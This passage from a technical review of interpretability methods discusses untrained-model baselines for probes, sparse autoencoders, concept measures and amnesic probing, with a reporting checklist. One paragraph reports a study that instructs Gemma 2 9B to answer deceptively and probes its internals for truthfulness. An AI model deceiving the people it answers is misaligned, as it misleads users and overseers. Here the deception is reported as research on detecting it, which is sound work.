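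This is hard to reconcile with earlier results. Ray Choudhury and Kalra found that a linear probe on BERT's top layer was 31 points more accurate with the trained model than with an untrained one. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments on LSTMs, the gap exceeded 20 points when the probe was trained on about 500 sentences. With gaps of that size, an untrained copy should almost never reach the trained model's score. The datasets and probes differed, but it is not obvious why that would matter so much.

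In the third task, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of their names. The trained model was Pythia-160m, a small GPT-style model, and the untrained copies were random-layers models. The score was *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains.

A probe on the embedding layer alone did far better than guessing, with a *Z* of about 100. At the last layer, the random-layers copies still had an *R*² of about 0.38. The trained model was only slightly better, but the copies varied so little that its lead in the final layers had a *Z* of about 25. A probe can therefore recover most of the apparent map of the world without any training of the later layers.

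Méloux and colleagues' comparison with untrained copies does not establish their conclusion that the model eventually learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. They report that random layers make the coordinates harder to read, as Acs and colleagues found for grammar, so the trained model could beat the copies without improving on its own embedding layer. The embedding layer's score would settle the question, but one version of the paper gives it as 0.12, which cannot be right if random layers lower it to 0.38.

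### Five null models and the questions they answer

Full re-initialisation is one of several null models that Méloux and colleagues recommend. Each preserves different parts of the system, so each tests a different claim.

| Null model | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-initialisation | All the weights are random | Would the architecture, tokenizer and probe give this score without training? |
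| Re-initialising a single block | One layer gets random weights | Does the score depend on what this layer learned? |
| Random rotation | A random matrix rotates a layer's hidden states | Does the finding depend on individual dimensions? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The weights come from an earlier point in training | How much training does the score require? |
| Shuffled labels | Examples get each other's labels | Would the procedure score this well if labels and text were unrelated? |

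Rotation is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe. If *Q* is the rotation and *A* the probe's weights, then

*Ah* = (*AQ*ᵀ)(*Qh*)

so the probe can undo the rotation by adjusting its weights. Every rotated copy would get the same score as the original, and the p-value would be 1. Rotation is a good null model for claims about single numbers in a hidden state, for example that dimension 212 is positive for animals.

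Re-initialising a single block gives the layers above it inputs unlike any they received in training, so a lower probe score in those layers may reflect this disruption as well as the loss of what the block had learned.

Checkpoints from one training run are not independent random draws, so the p-value formula doesn't apply to them. They can still show when a property becomes readable, as in Li and Subramani's experiments with OLMo and Pythia.

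Several of these null models take little compute, even for large language models. A rotation or a re-initialised block requires at most one more pass of the data through the model, and shuffled labels require only a new probe.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

The same control is useful for methods that don't start from a labelled property. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each hidden state *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

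*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

The directions *d* are the same for all inputs, and nearly all the coefficients *z* are zero for any one input. Each direction is a candidate feature. Researchers try to work out what it represents from the texts in which it is active, often by asking a language model for an explanation.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four null models:

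- the model at the start of its training
- a fully random model whose weight matrices had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embedding and output layers
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for each token, even when the same word appeared twice

Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, used example texts to write an explanation for each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. It then read texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the AUROC of these judgments, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

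The average scores were similar for trained and untrained models and much lower for the noise control. Heap and colleagues also published details of two randomly sampled features per layer for Pythia-6.9B, and the table shows those from five layers. "Spread" uses entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity is distributed over the vocabulary, and it is close to 0 for a feature active on a single subword.

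| Layer | Trained, score | Trained, spread | Random layers, score | Random layers, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.93 | 0.22, 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.99, 0.84 | 0.10, 0.23 | 0.62, 0.95 | 0.35, 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.80, 0.96 | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.83, 0.66 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| 12 | 0.84, 0.97 | 0.44, 0.16 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.03, 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.41, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.67 | 0.00, 0.15 |

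The ten features average 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the random-layers model and 0.51 for the noise control. With only ten features per model and so much variation, the difference between the trained and random-layers models could be due to chance.

When the noise control removes word identity, the scores fall to chance. The high scores on untrained models therefore depend on each subword having a consistent vector. The autoencoder for Pythia-6.9B has about 262,000 directions, enough for a separate feature for each of the roughly 50,000 subwords in the vocabulary.

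The trained and random-layers models differ more in their kinds of features than in their scores. At layer 16, one feature of the random-layers model is active only on "record" and scores 0.97. A trained feature at the same layer scores 0.96 but is active on various numbers used as identifiers, such as those in street addresses. Heap and colleagues found that, more generally, features in trained models spread over more tokens with depth, while those in untrained models stayed tied to one or a few. Some trained features were widely spread and easy to explain.

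The randomisation method also mattered. On several measures, models with random weights that matched the trained weights' mean and variance resembled the trained model more than the model at the start of training did. The scale of the weights is therefore part of the null model, and researchers should report it.

### Replies to Heap and colleagues

The first version of the paper, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that sparse autoencoders give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* contains several objections.

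Anthropic had already used this control in 2023, when it trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts like computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

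The commenter who made this point also blamed the scoring method. Single-token features are the easiest to explain because "active on this token" is a simple hypothesis to test, so an untrained model with many such features gets a high average score. The published details support this objection. The commenter still considered the paper a valid contribution because it tested many layers and added controls.

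The commenter also argued that an autoencoder on an untrained transformer would not find features for a token's position. That depends on the architecture. In an untrained BERT, the input position vectors are as large as the word vectors, so an autoencoder might well find position features.

In the current version of the paper, Heap and colleagues make the narrower claim that high average scores do not prove that autoencoders find learned features in trained models. They now state that their result does not mean autoencoders fail to find these features. This narrower claim fits their evidence better.

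The estimate of how much scores vary between seeds covers only Pythia-70M and uses five seeds. Each version of Pythia-6.9B took about 70 hours on one graphics processor, so a full test with 100 untrained copies would take about 7,000 hours. The same test would take about 100 hours for Pythia-70M.

However, adding more untrained copies would not make the explanation score a better measure of learning. If trained and untrained models both score highly, a more precise p-value only gives more certainty that a small difference exists. A score that also reflects how widely features spread over tokens would separate trained from untrained models much better, even with few copies.

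### Randomising the autoencoder instead

The autoencoder can also produce high scores without learning much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained transformers but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to their random starting values. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these restricted autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and the share of variance explained in the hidden states (0.79 against 0.85).

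In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, though all four explained 71% of the variance.

These partly random autoencoders measure how high a score can be when the autoencoder has learned little, whereas the untrained transformers used by Heap and colleagues measure how high it can be when the language model has learned nothing. Both controls are needed to support a claim that an autoencoder has found what a language model learned.

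### A score that untrained models fail

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, report a measure that clearly separates trained from untrained models. They look only at whether each number in a hidden state is positive or negative, without training a probe or an autoencoder. For 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they score how well the sign of a single dimension separates the concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary. A concept counts as found if any dimension scores at least 0.75.

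| Model | Untrained score | Trained score | Concepts found in the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

They also searched for concepts without supplying word lists, starting from 200 tokens. The search found nothing in the untrained Qwen and Gemma models and a single group in Mistral, which included "widely", "itched" and "installed".

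Word identity helps little here because each concept covers many words. Those words have unrelated random vectors, so a dimension should have the same sign for most animal words only by chance. By contrast, a feature that recognises a single word does well on the scores Heap and colleagues use.

Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the untrained models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between the input embeddings that survive the random layers. This explanation requires trained embeddings. If the embedding layer was also random, as "random weights" suggests, related words would not have had similar embeddings to begin with.

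Chance is a simpler explanation, because the score is for the best of thousands of dimensions. For 50 random words and 2,560 independent dimensions, the best dimension should typically score about 0.63. Nalagatla and colleagues checked this on their trained models with 100 random sets of 50 words, and 95% of the sets scored below a cutoff of 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the model. Untrained Qwen and Gemma score below that cutoff, so only Mistral's 0.679 may need another explanation. This comparison is approximate. The trained models scored higher on real concepts in this check (0.85 to 0.88) than in the table above, so the two may not use exactly the same scale.

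Each model had one seed. The gap is large enough that more seeds would probably not change the overall result, but they could show whether Mistral's 11 concepts are specific to that set of random weights.

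## When does the comparison support a claim about the trained model, and when does it mislead?

If a trained model clearly beats its untrained copies, training has made the property easier for that probe to predict. But the lead may come entirely from better word vectors, not from context, and even a very large lead doesn't show that the model uses the property when it predicts words.

The table matches four common claims with the comparisons they need.

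| Claim | Role of an untrained copy | Baseline or test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Training added something | Sufficient if the trained model wins, and hard to replace | Fully random copies |
| The information comes from context | Not sufficient | The same word without context, or words whose label depends on context |
| The model represents a category beyond individual words | Not sufficient, but a useful check | Words new to the probe, and matched random categories |
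| The model uses the information | Beside the point | Removing the information from the model |

### Six baselines for one score

The probes of Acs and colleagues average 90.4% accuracy on trained mBERT, which is 5.4 to 49.4 points above the baselines.

| Baseline | Accuracy | mBERT's lead | What can produce the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 41.0% | 49.4 | Word forms, the probe's labels, training |
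| Fully random mBERT | 67.0% | 23.4 | Training of any of mBERT's weights |
| Random-layers mBERT | 73.5% | 16.9 | Training of the later layers, and damage by the random ones |
| mBERT's own embedding layer | 80.0% | 10.4 | What the trained layers add to the word vectors |
| FastText word vectors | 83.3% | 7.1 | Context, and differences between the two systems' word knowledge |
| Letter-by-letter network | 85.0% | 5.4 | Knowledge that 2,000 labelled sentences don't supply |

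The 49.4 points are very weak evidence of what mBERT learned, since the fully random model also gets 26.0 of them. The remaining 23.4 points are how much training mBERT improved this probe's accuracy with this amount of data.

The figure of 16.9 points is too high an estimate of what the later layers add, because random layers make the trained embeddings harder to decode. The 10.4-point lead over the embedding layer is a better estimate.

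The 7.1-point lead over fastText does not measure the contribution of context alone. FastText was trained on different text and builds its vectors from character sequences, so its vectors may contain more information than mBERT's about some word forms and less about others. If they contain more, the lead understates what context contributes.

The letter-by-letter network has about as many parameters as the probe and learns from the same labels, so mBERT's 5.4-point lead is good evidence that its earlier training supplied something the labels could not. The lead doesn't measure everything mBERT learned, because both systems may have learned some of the same things, such as that "-ed" marks the past tense. On adjective tense, which only the Estonian data cover, the network scored 100% and mBERT 98.0%, but this doesn't mean that mBERT's representations contain no information about Estonian tense.

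The average also hides large differences between properties. MBERT leads the network by 9.9 points on noun case, but by only 0.7 on verb number and 0.2 on verb gender.

An upper bound on accuracy, which Belinkov calls a skyline, shows how much larger the trained model's lead could have been. Acs and colleagues ran Stanza, a toolkit with a dedicated tagger for each language, which averaged 91.4% across all but the six Albanian tasks. The probe on mBERT scored close to that, so on many tasks a better model could hardly have scored higher.

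### Training added something

A lead over fully random copies is enough to support this claim if it is larger than the variation between copies and every probe gets the same data. FastText and the letter-by-letter network are poor substitutes for this control because they differ from mBERT in architecture as well as training, so mBERT could score below either of them and still have learned a great deal.

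If the trained model doesn't score higher than the untrained copy, the result is much harder to interpret, because the control can be too strong. Untrained vectors preserve word identity well, so if a probe can solve the task by memorising words, the untrained copy may score as high as the trained model regardless of what training added.

The sentiment experiment of Méloux and colleagues may be such a case. A revised version of their paper reports the test with 100 untrained copies, and still no layer of trained BERT is significantly better. At the usual threshold of 0.05, at least five copies must have matched or beaten trained BERT at each layer. This doesn't show that BERT's vectors contain no information about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues warn against the same reading of the layers that failed the test in their part-of-speech experiment because, they write, much of the information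 is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

A researcher can check whether the task is too easy to show a difference between the trained and untrained models by training the probes on fewer labels or testing them on new words. If the trained model then scores higher, the original task was too easy to memorise. If it doesn't, there is stronger evidence that training added little, though another probe might still find a difference.

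The control can also be too weak because the probe on the untrained copy has not finished learning. This may have happened with Ray Choudhury and Kalra's untrained BERT, which scored far below Zhang and Bowman's word-only baseline on similar text.

When labels are plentiful and many words repeat, an untrained copy that scores far below the word-only baseline is a poor control. Training the probe for longer, rescaling the hidden states or reading a lower layer may fix this.

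To support a claim about the trained model's later layers, a probe on those layers should outperform probes on both the random-layers copies and the model's own embedding layer. In the revised version of Méloux and colleagues' geography experiment, a probe on Pythia-160m's embedding layer explains about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, against about 38% for the random-layers copies. The trained model's slight lead over the copies therefore doesn't establish that its later layers added to the geographic information in its embeddings.

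### The information comes from context

A lead over untrained copies cannot establish that a trained transformer has learned to use context. fastText gives a word the same vector in every sentence, yet it beats the fully random mBERT by 16.3 points and the random-layers mBERT by 9.8. A trained transformer that had learned excellent word vectors and nothing about context could win by just as much.

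The baseline for this claim has to include everything the probe can learn from the words alone. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probes a language model for which of ten emotions a description conveys. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the probe reaches 63.6% accuracy at layer 11. But a classifier that sees only weighted word counts reaches 54.6%, and a probe on the token embeddings reaches 54.5%, so only about 9 of the 53.6 points above chance require anything more than the words.

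Some of those 9 points probably come from context, but a layer can also make a word's own vector easier for a linear probe to classify. Random layers can do this too, as Wieting and Kiela found when they expanded word vectors with a random matrix. A copy with random layers would therefore be a useful second control for measuring how much of the 9 points such effects can produce.

Tests in which the word alone doesn't determine the label are more direct. In "The Met is closing soon", an example from Ray Choudhury and Kalra, "Met" is a noun, although "met" is usually a verb. A probe that labels such words correctly in both uses must rely partly on context.

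Masking the target word has a similar effect. The probe of Acs and colleagues still reaches 75.8% on mBERT with the target masked, against a majority baseline of 41.0%. At least 34.8 points must come from the rest of the sentence, apart from anything the probe infers from the target's position. This shows that the context is informative when the word is missing. It doesn't show how much the context adds when the word is visible, because the two often provide the same information.

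Both tests can show that context matters without an untrained copy. The copy is needed to show that the model learned to gather that context during training, because random attention also mixes in other words. In an untrained LSTM or GPT-style model, this mixture can be quite informative.

### The model represents a category beyond individual words

A probe can predict "past tense" for 500 verbs because their vectors have something in common, or because it has memorized each verb's label. Only the first would justify saying that the model represents a category. Distinguishing the two requires testing the probe on words that were not in its training data.

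An untrained copy is useful for checking a test on new words. If the copy scores well above the majority baseline, a shortcut is still available, probably a shared ending. The fully random mBERT reaches 67.0% on new target words, which suggests such a shortcut.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra's filtered test sets provide some evidence that trained BERT encodes word categories. Removing the memorisable items from the test set of the English Web Treebank, a second part-of-speech dataset, widened trained BERT's lead over the untrained copy from 31 points to 54 (79.7% against 25.9%). The probe could hardly have reached 79.7% by memorising labels, so it must have generalised from other words or used the context.

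Still, words in the same category often share other features. Nouns and verbs, for instance, differ in frequency, length and typical endings, and a probe might use any of these to generalise. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a control designed for this problem. It probes the vectors that Pythia-160M uses to score each possible next token, at 32 checkpoints. The probes predict whether a token belongs to a category in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

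One of its controls replaces each category with random tokens of similar frequency, type, token length and vector length. A probe can memorise which training tokens belong to this artificial category, but only the matched features can help it classify new tokens. The paper also trains a probe on those features alone. If a probe for the real category beats both controls, the category's members must have something else in common.

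Matched random categories are a better control here than an untrained copy, because they use the trained model's own vectors. If the trained model beats an untrained copy with random embeddings, word frequency could still explain the difference, since frequency affects trained vectors but not random ones. The untrained copy is more informative when the measure requires many words to behave alike, as in Nalagatla and colleagues' search for single dimensions that separate whole concepts, because word identity then gives an untrained model little advantage.

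Even with these controls, the probe may have found something that merely correlates with the category. Past-tense verbs occur more often in stories, for example, so a direction for narrative text could predict tense fairly well. Testing the probe on other kinds of text would reduce this risk.

### Do critics and defenders of the baseline disagree?

Acs and colleagues reject untrained models as baselines because probes on them rely on word identity. Ray Choudhury and Kalra keep the comparison but clean the test data first. Méloux and colleagues base their statistical test on the untrained copy. Much of this disagreement arises because the groups have different claims in mind.

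Acs and colleagues mainly want to know whether mBERT knows morphology, the grammar of word forms. They worry that a baseline that picks up only low-level patterns could be misleading, and they are right for claims about context or abstract categories. But they also use the control to support the simpler claim that pre-training has an effect, describing the poor scores of untrained models as "another proof of the effect of pre-training".

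Méloux and colleagues ask how much of a result comes from the trained computation. They argue that random guessing is a bad baseline because it doesn't separate what the model computes from what is already in the input. In their view, a baseline that gets its accuracy from word identity is working as intended. They also write that "different nulls answer different questions" and that researchers should report their choice, which is compatible with the concern of Acs and colleagues.

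Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute the problem to the test sets. They argue that if most items can be solved by memorising, similar scores for trained and untrained models are due to the data. Their remedy works well for the category claim but is less suitable for measuring how much training adds on ordinary text, where most words are familiar and memorising is a good strategy. They limit their conclusions to the 17 datasets they examined.

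Researchers disagree about what to do when an untrained copy's probe accuracy comes close to the trained model's. Acs and colleagues would drop the copy, Ray Choudhury and Kalra would change the test set, and Méloux and colleagues would report that the result is not significant. Dropping the copy seems the worst option, because it discards the evidence that the task is easy to memorise.

Acs and colleagues object to a baseline that relies on word forms, but their objection also applies to the one they prefer. Their letter-by-letter network relies on the target word even more than mBERT does, and it scores 18 points higher than the fully random mBERT. The untrained control is also not too strong in their data. They used different target words in the training and test sets, and trained mBERT still beat the control by 23.4 points.

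### The model uses the information

Beating any of these baselines does not show that the model uses a property, because the comparisons measure the probe's predictions, not the model's. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) treats word memorisation by the probe and information the model doesn't use as separate problems, with control tasks addressing only the first and interventions addressing the second.

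Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes properties that cannot help with its training task. They trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one set of encoders, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish the answers. They then probed these encoders for tense and compared them with encoders trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

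The probes did almost equally well on both versions. With a bidirectional LSTM that averages its hidden states, they predicted tense with 82.8% accuracy when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had varied. Ravichander and colleagues ran the same comparison for subject number and object number, using four encoders for each of the three properties. In all 12 comparisons, accuracy on the two versions differed by at most 2.6 points.

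Much of the information came from the trained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues gave an encoder random word vectors and trained it on the full dataset, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, against a majority baseline of 50%. Probes still recovered the useless property about as accurately as the potentially useful one (63.1% against 63.8% with the averaging LSTM).

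No target verb occurred in both the probe's training and test data, so the probe could not have memorised the targets themselves. It may have relied on other verbs in the sentence, which usually share the target's tense in this dataset.

In a further experiment, the encoders had to decide whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The "c" was pure noise, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Larger encoders preserved it better than smaller ones.

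An untrained copy could help explain this last result, since a random LSTM would presumably pass on the "c" as well. It would show how much useless information the architecture preserves by default, but not whether the trained encoder uses the rest. These experiments used LSTMs and summed word vectors, so the amounts may differ in transformers, but the logical point holds for any architecture.

### Removing a property to see whether it matters

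Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from BERT's last hidden layer and measuring how well the model still predicted words. First, they trained a linear classifier with weights *W* to predict the property. Next, they applied a projection *P* to every hidden state *h*, chosen so that

*WPh* = 0

This deletes the directions the classifier relied on and leaves the others unchanged. They then trained a new classifier on the result, deleted its directions too, and repeated these steps until no linear classifier did noticeably better than the majority baseline.

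Deleting directions from the 768-dimensional vectors does some damage whatever the directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words that were visible in the input, which was 94% without any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct, property deleted | Words correct, random directions deleted |
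|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to the effects of deleting information. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, well above the majority baseline of 59.3%, but deleting this information did not lower performance. Deleting coarse parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random directions.

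The evidence is strongest for coarse parts of speech. For grammatical links, the method deleted nearly the whole vector, and random deletion did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also checked whether BERT recovered when they supplied the correct labels and retrained the output layer. It recovered for the other properties but only partly for grammatical links, so deleting the links had also removed unrelated information.

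Their finding of no correlation between probe accuracy and importance rests on just six properties. With so few, even a strong correlation could fail to reach significance. The phrase result also depends on the setting. When BERT predicted masked words, which is closer to its training, deleting information about phrase starts and ends lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random deletion did. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

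A later paper, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), tested two alternatives to repeated deletion. Mean projection deletes only the directions that separate the average vectors of the classes, and LEACE is designed to remove a property while changing the vectors as little as possible. Both passed the information controls in two settings where the original procedure did not. The large drops in the table are therefore less reliable than the general point that a readable property can be unimportant.

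### Recent comparisons of probes and interventions

Newer models can show the same mismatch. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measured how well linear directions identify the broader concept a term belongs to, and how well the same directions control the model's word predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly high on both measures. For Qwen3 14B, accuracy was often reasonable, but the directions had only a weak effect on the model's output.

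In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness on Gemma 2 9B. They had instructed the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

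Removing features that were on both lists changed the model's answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed it in 6% of cases, and removing random features changed it in 1%. On statements not used in the ranking, the difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. Some difference was expected because the shared features had been selected partly for their influence on the answer. The more informative result is that many features that ranked high for the probe had so little influence, even though earlier work had shown that the probe's direction as a whole affects the model's answers.

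A low probe score is weak evidence that a model ignores a property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patches showing an object influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same patches, but replacing those patches' hidden states hardly affected the answer.

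Probing can still suggest which properties to test for an effect on a model's behaviour. Belinkov cites a 2021 study in which properties that were easier to extract, as measured by shorter codelengths, were more likely to influence a model's predictions. Testing for that influence requires an intervention, and the control should be an equally large random change to the trained model. An untrained copy cannot be the control because it makes no meaningful predictions that an intervention could disrupt.

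### A short reporting procedure

1. **Untrained copy.** Use fully random copies for claims about training as a whole. For claims about the later layers, use random-layers copies and also report the trained embedding layer's score. State the scale of the random weights, since it determines how much word identity survives.

2. **Seeds.** Use at least 20 copies, and report the lead in points as well as the *p*-value. State how many copies matched the trained model. *Learning to Read Out*, which uses 20 random controls per category, points out that its 95th-percentile threshold lies between the two highest control scores. A result can therefore pass it without beating every control.

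3. **Layer.** Report every layer, or choose the best one on tuning data separately for the trained model and each copy. Trained mBERT does best in its upper layers, while word identity in an untrained model is clearest near the input. Comparing only the top layers can make the control too weak.

4. **Probe and data.** Give every probe the same design and the same labels, and repeat the comparison with several amounts of data. In *From Encoding to Generation*, accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320. Running the baselines at each size as well shows whether the lead depends on having few labels. The type of probe may matter less, as linear and larger probes differed by under 0.25 points from the standard one in the tests of Acs and colleagues on trained models.

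5. **Word-only baseline.** If words recur between training and test data, use a table of each word's most frequent label. If they don't, use a classifier that sees only the subwords or the ending. Report accuracy separately for familiar, ambiguous and new words.

6. **Wording of the claim.** State what the probe could read and compared with what. For mBERT, the figures support this sentence: "A small probe with 2,000 labelled sentences predicts the grammar of new words 23.4 points more accurately from trained mBERT than from one fully random copy, and 10.4 points more accurately than from mBERT's own embedding layer." A claim that mBERT uses this grammar to predict words would need an intervention.
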